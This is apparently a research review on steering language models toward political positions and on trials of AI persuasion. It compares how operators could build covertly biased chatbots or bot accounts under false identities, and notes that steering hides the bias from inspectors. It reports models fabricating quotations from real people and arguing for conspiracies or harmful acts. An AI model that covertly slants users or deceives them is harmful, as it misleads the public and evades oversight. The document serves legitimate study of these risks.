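Tam prints completions for five of the 150 prompts. They took these positions:

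| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | In favour | Against |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | In favour | Against |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Against repeal | Against repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Against | Mixed: calls it a power grab, then defends its legality |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Praise | "The radical left", but a moderate in Vermont |

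Seven of these ten completions fit the direction of steering reasonably well, and three do not. Most supporters of "packing" the Supreme Court, which means adding seats to it, are Democrats. Yet the model called the idea a "grave threat" to democracy when steered left. When steered right, it called the idea "a power grab by Trump", then wrote that Congress had changed the number of justices before and could lawfully set it at 13. On Obamacare, the model steered right wrote that people with pre-existing conditions could face higher costs, and it listed medical charities opposed to repeal.

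Tam counts the Obamacare pair as a change of register because both completions reach the same conclusion but appeal to different authorities. That description is fair, but it makes "systematic" a weak claim. A campaign for repeal would have received an argument against repeal. Tam gives no success rate for the 150 prompts, so readers can't tell whether seven out of ten is typical.

The paper's table also leaves out what the unmodified model writes. It compares the steered completions with those of an ablated model, from whose activations Tam removed the partisan direction. The ablated model isn't neutral either. It completed the Medicare for All prompt with a conservative line, "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Without the unmodified model's completions, it is hard to say how much the steering changed the output.

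Tam also steered the model on five everyday questions that weren't obviously political. Asked where to move in the US, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when steered right. Steering made no political difference to its advice on cars or home energy. Asked about the biggest challenge facing young people, the model mentioned affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage when steered right, though these sound more like concerns of the left. These results suggest that a covertly biased chatbot could slant some conversations that aren't about politics, but not reliably in the intended direction.

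Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, ran a stricter test on a quite different trait. They changed a single number inside a small model to make a fictional texting partner more distant, and for comparison made equally large changes at three randomly chosen places. Three other language models rated the distance of the replies from 1 to 5 without being shown which reply was which. The unsteered replies averaged about 1.1, those with random changes 1.2 to 2.0, and those with the intended change 2.6 to 3.0. Because the random changes also had some effect, a comparison with only the unsteered model would have exaggerated how much of the effect came from the chosen number. Tests that compare a partisan vector with only the unsteered model could have the same problem.

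### Invented quotations from real people

Tam regards false attribution as the most serious of the three patterns. At the lowest strength in the experiment, steering to the right on Medicare for All produced a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman at the time of the tweets, about a "massive tax increase" of 20% to 30%. Steering to the left elsewhere produced invented remarks by the public health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky. Tam could find no source for the statements.

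In the Supreme Court example, steering to the left led the model to attribute the "grave threat" line to Barack Obama, a prominent Democrat, although the line makes the opposing side's argument. This contradicts Tam's claim that the partisan direction reliably matches speakers to the positions of their side.

It is also unclear how much of the fabrication is due to steering. After ablation, the model attributed its attack on court packing to the legal commentator Jonathan Turley and gave a false date and time of publication. The prompts may be partly responsible, since a fragment such as "Repealing Obamacare would" reads like the start of a news story, and news stories quote people. Separating the two causes would require counts of invented sources with and without steering, which Tam does not give.

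A false quotation could make propaganda more convincing by borrowing someone's authority. But the person quoted can deny it, and one exposed fake can discredit the account that posted it. To avoid this, an operator would need to check every text for invented sources, as well as checking that it argues for the intended side.

### Side effects on the writing

The essay that contradicted itself on same-sex marriage fits a wider pattern. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended changes in the writing of three steered models with eight or nine billion parameters. They used 8,284 questions on 11 subjects, including opposition to LGBTQ rights, and steered the models towards both possible answers. A language model scored the steered and unsteered texts on 15 qualities, such as formality and use of evidence, and its scores agreed moderately well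 with a human's.

Adarsh and colleagues ran a separate statistical test for each combination of model, subject and quality. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of its tests and contradiction in 91%, although both remained less common than the other qualities. Support for claims fell in 49% of its tests and rose in 33%. Formality also fell more often than it rose. Depth of reasoning increased in Qwen and decreased in Llama and Gemma.

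The steered texts were more ambiguous, more contradictory and contained less evidence, which might make them less persuasive, but Adarsh and colleagues didn't test this with readers. Informal writing may even suit a social media post. They could repair much of the damage by adding a second vector for the affected quality, such as formality. This restored the original level in 78% of the cases they tried, and the model still preferred the intended answer in about 93%. Of the 484 repaired texts they read, 74% had no obvious defects and 16% were repetitive.

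### One axis and many positions

All of the political vectors above run along a broad axis, usually from left to right. Campaigns tend to want something narrower, such as votes against a particular bill or support for a tariff. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing steering on a specific policy, using the ADVANCE Act, a US law that promotes nuclear energy. The law was too recent for Llama 2 to know about, so they gave the model a list of neutral facts and asked for an opinion. In the samples they published, the model supported the law whichever way they steered it. It wrote about the climate and marginalised communities when steered left, and about energy security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

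Kim and colleagues see this as a success, since the law had support from both parties and the model produced reasons that each side might give. This would also help someone who wants to persuade two audiences to support the same policy. It would not help an opponent of the law, because steering the model left or right changed its reasons but not its conclusion. On a strike by car workers, where the parties do disagree, steering to the right did change the conclusion. The published sample is a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary.

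Voters' views don't fit on a single axis either. In the survey data of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), conservative positions on different issues tended to go together, but many issues did not line up neatly with the main axis. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up separate concepts, so they learn a separate vector for each political dimension. This brings steering closer to a chosen position, though each dimension is still broader than a specific bill.

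Tam examined the partisan direction at layer 18 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many narrow features. Of the ten features with the most weight, five were recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. A further feature responded to heated language from both parties. Adding the whole direction therefore pushes the model towards certain subjects and a tone as well as a position, which could explain why some completions sound partisan but argue for the wrong side.

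The axis also reflects American politics. When Kim and colleagues used their probes to rank 411 political parties worldwide, the correlation with expert scores was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for US lawmakers. The correlation stayed high in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Britain, but was weak or even negative in some other countries. An operator in those countries would need local texts to build a vector.

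### From a quiz answer to an argument

A model can choose "agree" without being able to defend the statement. The question format affects results even without steering. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work by Paul Röttger and others in which models often stayed neutral or refused on multiple-choice questions but took sides when they could answer freely. Adarsh and colleagues generated full texts, but they judged whether steering had worked by which of two fixed answers the model assigned a higher probability. That result can stay the same even if the text drifts or contradicts itself.

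Vectors also transfer unreliably between tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that some traits barely show up in the text, and that success on a new task depends on how naturally the trait fits it. When several vectors were combined, each added trait weakened the effect and made the text less coherent. A campaign that wanted a position, a persona and a regional style in the same post would run into this problem.

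None of these experiments tested whether a vector built for one side of a single policy keeps long arguments on that side. Kim and colleagues' essays come closest, but the samples they published run to fewer than 200 words. A proper test would steer a model towards a specific position, such as opposition to a particular housing bill, and ask it for letters, replies to hostile comments and full-length articles. Human readers who didn't know the intended side would record which side each text took and whether it gave usable reasons. The test would also need unsteered texts and texts steered with random vectors for comparison.

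Every political steering experiment described here also used a small model, with between seven and nine billion parameters, which can fit on a single graphics processor. Tam warns that larger models may spread partisanship over several layers or resist steering in ways that an eight-billion-parameter model does not. The results could also improve with size, because a model that writes better to begin with can lose more fluency before its arguments become incoherent.

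## Whether steering does more than a prompt or fine-tuning

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also prompt or fine-tune it, so steering matters only where it does something that prompting and fine-tuning can't.

### How far a written persona moves a model

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a political quiz of 70 statements. The system prompt contained either no persona, as a baseline, or one of 12 personas, each a description of 70 to 250 words addressed to the model ("You believe..."). The personas ranged from moderate to radical in four directions: economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian. Each model took the quiz ten times under each condition, giving 63,700 answers in total.

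The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation on an axis from progress to tradition, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona's share is high partly because Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that span the spectrum. The small share for model choice doesn't come from that design, since a model that kept its position across personas would have raised it. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, the average score on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty) fell from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. Prompt length doesn't explain these shifts. A neutral persona as long as the radical ones moved a DeepSeek model by about 4 points, while the four radical personas moved it by 38 on average.

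Open-weight models also follow personas if they are large enough. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass Test, varying the language, the wording and the order of the options. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Nadeem and colleagues' steering moved Portuguese and Zulu answers by about 1.7 points on a scale of the same length, although they were aiming for the centre. The smallest Gemma, with one billion parameters, barely responded to any persona. More detailed persona descriptions moved the larger models further from the centre but made no difference to models with fewer than eight billion parameters.

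Some positions are hard to reach with a prompt. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next most radical. In a follow-up with personas that specified both an economic and a social position, every model came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones, which are uncommon combinations in politics. The open-weight models had a similar problem with an authoritarian left-wing persona. Across all but the smallest of them, 74% of economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, where chance would give 50%. The models almost never refused. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma with this persona rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation.

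Bućan and colleagues argue that prompting can't remove such limits, and that correcting them takes fine-tuning, retraining or changing the activations. That would give steering an advantage over prompting, but they did not test it. The quiz may also contribute to the limits, because its questions link the two axes. A vector learned from the US Congress may not help, since American parties combine many of the same positions.

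### Whether models will argue on request

Choosing an answer on a quiz is easier than arguing for it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would argue for a claim when told to. Its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and calls for plainly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder. The system prompt tells the model to persuade a user of the claim. GPT-4o plays a user who doubts the claim, and also judges whether each reply attempts to persuade. On a sample of replies, its judgements matched those of the majority of three researchers 84% of the time.

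Every model argued for the harmless claims. On controversial issues, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all closed models, ever declined. The two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, complied. Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, and Tam steered its Instruct version, so a steering vector had little refusal to overcome on ordinary political questions. Llama did refuse to argue for some conspiracy theories and nearly all of the plainly harmful claims. In a small replication in January 2026, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy claims 85% to 100% of the time.

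Models were often more likely to promote a harmful act than to help with it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the plainly harmful acts, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

Some developers have since tightened their safeguards. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts and declined 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracies and undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. All three are closed models. If open-weight developers made similar changes, prompts would fail on more subjects, and there would be more reason to try steering or fine-tuning.

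### How steering caught up with prompting

Direct comparisons of prompting and steering have mostly used subjects other than politics. In *AxBench*, a benchmark from January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. Each test used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The models had to work a concept into their answers to everyday requests, and a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

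score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "bridge" in broken sentences.

Prompting clearly scored highest, and fine-tuning came second overall. Prompting scored 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.08 on the larger one, while steering at layer 20 with a difference of means scored 0.18 and 0.32. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did even worse, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought them close to the benchmark's result for LoRA by selecting and labelling the features more carefully. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. Their result suggests that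 part of the original gap came from how the vectors were chosen.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, narrowed the gap by treating a prompt as a form of steering. An instruction also changes the model's activations, and they measured that change. For example, they had a model answer under an instruction to flatter the user. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference was large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could become flattering, and close to zero at others.

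Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The improved method varies the amount:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall steering strength, and λ(h) is a number that a small trained function computes from the current activation. Where λ(h) is zero, the activation doesn't change. Heyman and Vandeputte trained z and λ together to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted model's. The best version does this at every layer.

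Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal coherence. One automatic judge scored how strongly an answer showed the trait, and another scored its coherence, both out of 100. The researchers adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent on average as the prompted ones, then compared the trait scores. For example, if the prompted answers have a coherence of 90, and a vector gives a trait score of 40 at a coherence of 92 and 50 at 88, its matched score is 45, halfway between the two.

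They averaged the results over three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

| Model | Simple steering | Improved method | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Simple steering here uses a difference of means at one layer. The token-by-token adjustment accounts for only a little of the improvement, since a fixed vector at every layer, trained in the same way to imitate the prompted activations, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. On the layer-20 AxBench tests, the improved method scored 0.87 and 1.12, beating prompting on both models, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

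Prompting also did better than steering on some more complicated instructions. In a test of formatting requests, such as writing exactly three sections, Gemma 2 9B followed 86% of the instructions when prompted and 72% with the best steering method. The results on three smaller models were closer, and steering did better on two of them. A campaign's brief might name a bill, an audience, a tone and a length, so it is more like these requests than like a single trait such as flattery. An operator can also combine the methods, and using both raised Gemma 2 9B's figure to 93% with almost no loss of coherence.

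The improved method also depends on prompting. For the three traits, the same model wrote the training examples in response to an instruction, and the failed answers were removed. If a model refuses the instruction, the operator would need examples from elsewhere, as in AxBench, where a stronger model wrote them.

Steering has a clearer advantage in adjusting the intensity of a trait. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make Llama 3.1 8B write with a given emotion. Prompts that included examples worked best, producing the intended emotion in up to 87% of texts, compared with about 75% for the best steering vectors that kept the text fluent. But asking for a stronger emotion raised the prompts' success rate only from 85% to 87%. Increasing the strength of one vector from 3 to 5 raised its success rate from 50% to 75%, but lowered fluency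 from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5.

### Persuasion without an instruction

The operator of a covertly biased chatbot might want it to argue for a view without a prompt telling it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied whether steering or fine-tuning makes one model, Qwen2.5 7B, do this. They used the 600 claims from the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation but removed the instruction to persuade. A simulated user still began by doubting the claim, and a judge recorded whether the model's first reply argued for it.

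They first steered the model with vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up, one layer at a time. It showed these traits but did not consistently try to persuade more often. The main exception was the vector for making things up, which raised persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. Attempts mostly fell slightly on harmless opinions, controversial issues and undermining human control.

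They then steered all the layers at once. Adding a full vector at every layer would pile up many copies of nearly the same push, so at each layer they added only the change from the layer before:

added at layer l = 5 × (vector for layer l − vector for layer l−1)

The additions then gradually add up to five times the current layer's vector. This steering slightly increased attempts to persuade on harmless facts and conspiracy theories for most traits, but reduced them in other categories. The model never argued for a plainly harmful act under any vector.

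A fourth vector targeted persuasion itself. Chang and colleagues made it from 36 pairs of examples in the evaluation's own data, with an attempt to persuade in only one example of each pair. It did no better than the other three. This may be due more to how the vector was made than to steering in general, since Ye and colleagues later found that finished text is a poor source of vectors.

Fine-tuning had much larger effects. After training on answers written in an "evil" persona, the model argued for 70% of the conspiracy theories, up from 23%, and for 82% of the plainly harmful acts, up from none. It argued for only 6% of the harmless facts, down from 91%, apparently because it had begun to argue for falsehoods.

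The more surprising result came from harmless training data. Chang and colleagues used a public collection of arguments on 56 uncontroversial claims. They removed the 280 arguments that used deception, which left 1,014. Training on these changed the share of claims that the model argued for without being told to:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
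| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The lack of change on controversial issues is partly due to the scoring. The fine-tuned model often took a firm side where the original had described both, but the judge counted only arguments for the listed claim. This would also be a problem for an operator with a political aim, because the training made the model more argumentative without fixing which side it took. The training took little computing power, with the longest experiments running for up to four hours on a single graphics processor.

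Chang and colleagues did not test a vector for a specific viewpoint, show the replies to people whose opinions might change, or have a person check the judge's labels. Their results are compatible with Tam's and with Kim and colleagues', because a vector can change which side a text takes without making the model more inclined to argue. Fine-tuning changed that inclination far more than any vector they tried.

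### Fine-tuning tested on readers

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how such training changes a model's effect on readers. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages, first on conspiracy websites, then on the collection of arguments that Chang and colleagues used, and finally on pairs of arguments so that it would favour the more persuasive one. They included the first stage because the model still refused a plain request to make a text more persuasive.

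They randomly assigned 835 people in the US to read neutral texts, texts from the model after one of the three stages, or texts from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The texts covered ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and all but the neutral ones were personalised. Participants gave their positions before and after reading.

The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the first stage alone, a fairly small effect. The third stage added nothing measurable (0.03), and GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones (−0.01). The effects depended on what people believed beforehand. The 0.30 figure compares two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't measure persuasion against a control group. The experiment had no steered model, and none of the steering experiments described so far measured attitude change.

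### Where steering has a real advantage

The three methods differ in what they require and in what they leave behind:

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model that takes instructions | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | The weights and control of the running model |
| Data | None, though examples help | About 1,000 examples in the cases above | From one pair of prompts to about 1,000 answers |
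| Cost per use | Reading the extra text | Almost nothing extra | A few additions per token |
| Fineness of control | Detailed content, coarse intensity | Depends on the training data; changes need retraining | Adjustable intensity, but a narrow usable range |
| Trace left in the prompt | The whole instruction | None | None |

Running a steered model takes about as much computation as running a prompted one. A 200-word persona prompt is roughly 270 tokens, and software can process it once and reuse the result in later conversations. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at all 32 layers takes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 additions per token, on top of the about 16 billion operations the model already performs.

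Steering offers little advantage over a prompt for writing posts under false identities. Current open-weight models will usually argue a political case on request, and a prompt can specify the bill, the audience and the position to argue. Readers never see the prompt, so it doesn't matter that steering leaves no trace in it. If a model refuses, steering might help, but there is stronger evidence that fine-tuning would.

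Steering is more useful to the operator of a covertly biased chatbot. A system prompt that tells the chatbot to favour one party could leak, and an employee or inspector who reads it will see the bias. Users can also sometimes override written instructions, which Heyman and Vandeputte mention as a reason to look beyond prompting. Steering and fine-tuning both avoid leaving a written instruction, but steering also lets the operator change the direction or strength of the bias from one conversation to the next without retraining. LoRA reduces this advantage, because an operator can train several small add-ons and switch between them.

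Steering's most distinctive advantage is finer control over a slight lean. Someone who wants a chatbot to favor one side a little, without sounding partisan, can lower the steering strength gradually, whereas words such as "slightly" in a prompt give only rough control. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments on steering emotions. In the political essays that Kim and colleagues studied, the slant followed the steering strength only loosely, so an operator couldn't assume that half the strength would produce half the bias.

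Steering might also hold a position better in long conversations. When Kowal and colleagues extended their conversations to ten turns, the models tried to persuade less often as they drifted onto other subjects or began to agree with the user. A steering vector acts on every new token, however far back the original instruction is. Researchers still need to test whether that keeps a model arguing for the same side after ten turns.

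## How much model-written arguments change minds, and what tailoring adds

The steering experiments analyzed only the models' text, so evidence on whether model-written arguments change minds has to come from trials of prompted and fine-tuned models. The main trials since late 2024 included more than 100,000 people. In most of them, researchers instructed the model to persuade, so the results are good evidence of what a prompted model can do in one conversation but weaker evidence of the effect of a model that only leans to one side.

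### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, people first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should rise to $15. Software then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which talks to a chatbot that argues for or against the statement, or to a control group, which does something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

The control group is needed because ratings change even without persuasion, for instance when people think a little longer the second time. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 60 out of 100 in the treatment group and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 60 − 51 = 9 points. Asking for people's attitudes beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because the researchers can account for each person's starting point.

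Trial results are easy to misread because some trials report people's average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, while others report the percentage who support the policy. Suppose five people score 20, 45, 48, 49 and 80, and an argument raises each score, and so the average, by 3 points. If any score above 50 counts as support, the number of supporters goes from one to three, a rise of 40 percentage points. A 20-point rise in support may therefore be no more impressive than a 10-point rise in average agreement.

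### What one conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these trials. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

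Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive (2.9 points) than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52% (3.6 points). These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

How a model was trained and instructed mattered more than its size. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

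*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that leading models were also more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies with a person or a model, without being told which. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary survey participants did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, with three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

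Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI match a debater's length and speed, with about 55 words per reply instead of 294 and a delay of about a minute and a half instead of less than a second. The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

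This is a problem for anyone who wants to run bots under false identities, because an account that answers a stranger with 300 words of argument within a second doesn't seem human. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points higher for seeming human, but almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments. A bot that has to pass for a person may therefore lose most of AI's advantage over a good human persuader, although it would still cost less to employ. A chatbot that people know is a chatbot doesn't need to limit the speed or length of its replies.

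Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven leading closed models on two American policies. Talking with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state fees at state colleges by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier study.

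These figures are shares of people, so they look larger than those on the 100-point scale. The comparison is also uneven in length, because the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment, several times what a speaker can fit into a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A campaign would care about the total effect, but the result doesn't show that a model is more persuasive per word than an advocate.

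Opinions about candidates seem to move less than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot talked with US voters for about six minutes. These conversations shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, including among people with strong party loyalties.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. In one of the experiments with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked with a professional fundraiser. But when the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.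 The same team also warns that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so a large shift in opinion may not change what people do.

### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most successful, presenting a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This difference is the 27% gain from prompting. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, a technique that human campaigners use to draw out people's experiences.

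The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Under the evidence instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. In the experiments with debaters, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect.

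When Chen and colleagues reused the same evidence instruction, however, it gave no overall advantage. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In individual conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people's views moved.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared group averages, while Chen and colleagues compared single conversations, where a model may bring out more evidence because the other person is resisting. The person's existing attitude could also explain Chen and colleagues' most striking association, that larger shifts went with suggestions to sign a petition or call a representative. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees with it. Chen and colleagues call these associations exploratory.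 Their result for GPT-5 is harder to explain away, because they assigned the instructions at random. It shows that asking a model for more evidence can backfire.

The experiment with the slowed-down AI is the best experimental evidence that volume matters, but the researchers changed the AI's length, speed and number of claims at once. When they compared conversations statistically, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. It seems that having more to say usually helps, though nobody yet knows exactly why.

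Accuracy tends to fall as models make more claims. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-checks rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the evidence instruction lowered accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the best settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

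The falsehoods appear to be a by-product, because when the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. People did not notice the falsehoods either. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

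False claims add more to persuasion when the position itself is false. Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. But instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracy theories. This is probably because few facts support a conspiracy theory, whereas many support each side of a debate over tax policy. A rule that chatbots must be accurate would therefore restrain someone spreading a hoax more than someone pushing an ordinary political position.

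The same experiments suggest a limit on how far such beliefs spread. Participants wrote mock social media posts after the conversation. Arguments against the conspiracy theory clearly improved the posts, while arguments for it changed them little.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

All of these models were instructed to argue. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also tested models without that instruction. They measured the positions of 43 models on different topics and picked those that leaned furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered a proposal on each topic. They were randomly assigned to talk with a left- or right-leaning model instructed to argue its side, a left- or right-leaning model instructed only to stay on topic, a neutral model, or no model.

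Pooled together, the leaning models moved people 3.5 points towards their positions. All of that came from the models with instructions to argue, which moved people over 10 points further than the uninstructed ones did. Without instructions, the models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. (Aldahoul and colleagues call the instructed condition "steering", but they used a system prompt and left the activations alone.)

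The null result occurred even though the models were not neutral in ordinary use. The researchers also asked other models 883 political questions that ChatGPT users had asked, and had a panel of three models judge the answers. The panel classed 21% of the answers from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, as liberal and 3% as conservative. Such a slant is easy to measure over hundreds of answers but apparently has little effect on someone who has one conversation.

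It could still add up over many conversations, and the eight-week experiment by Kalla, who also co-wrote the benchmark on campaign advertising, was designed to detect this. One group used the covertly biased chatbot, a second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot before having a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted views by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. On a finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation had more than ten times the effect on either measure.

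A small total effect could mean that the topic rarely came up, or that covert arguments are weak even when it does. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

These two experiments matter for viewpoint steering because its most distinctive advantage over a prompt is fine control of a slight lean, and the trials find the smallest effects for slight leans. But even one percentage point could matter to an operator with a large audience. Among ten million users, 100,000 would change sides on a policy, though many of them would not change their vote. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a chatbot that people consult about the news might have many more chances to influence them.

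### Tailoring the argument to the reader

People worry about arguments tailored to the reader, using facts such as age, party or personality, and about arguments tailored to the sponsor's exact position. Viewpoint steering is mainly a tool for the second kind, but most of the research is about the first.

The best-known positive result on tailoring arguments to readers is from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and in some debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, employment, education, ethnicity and political affiliation. According to the summary in *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), GPT-4 was about 80% more persuasive when it had this information. *Tailored Truths* also cites earlier work by Tappin and colleagues, in which messages targeted using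 a few demographic facts were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone.

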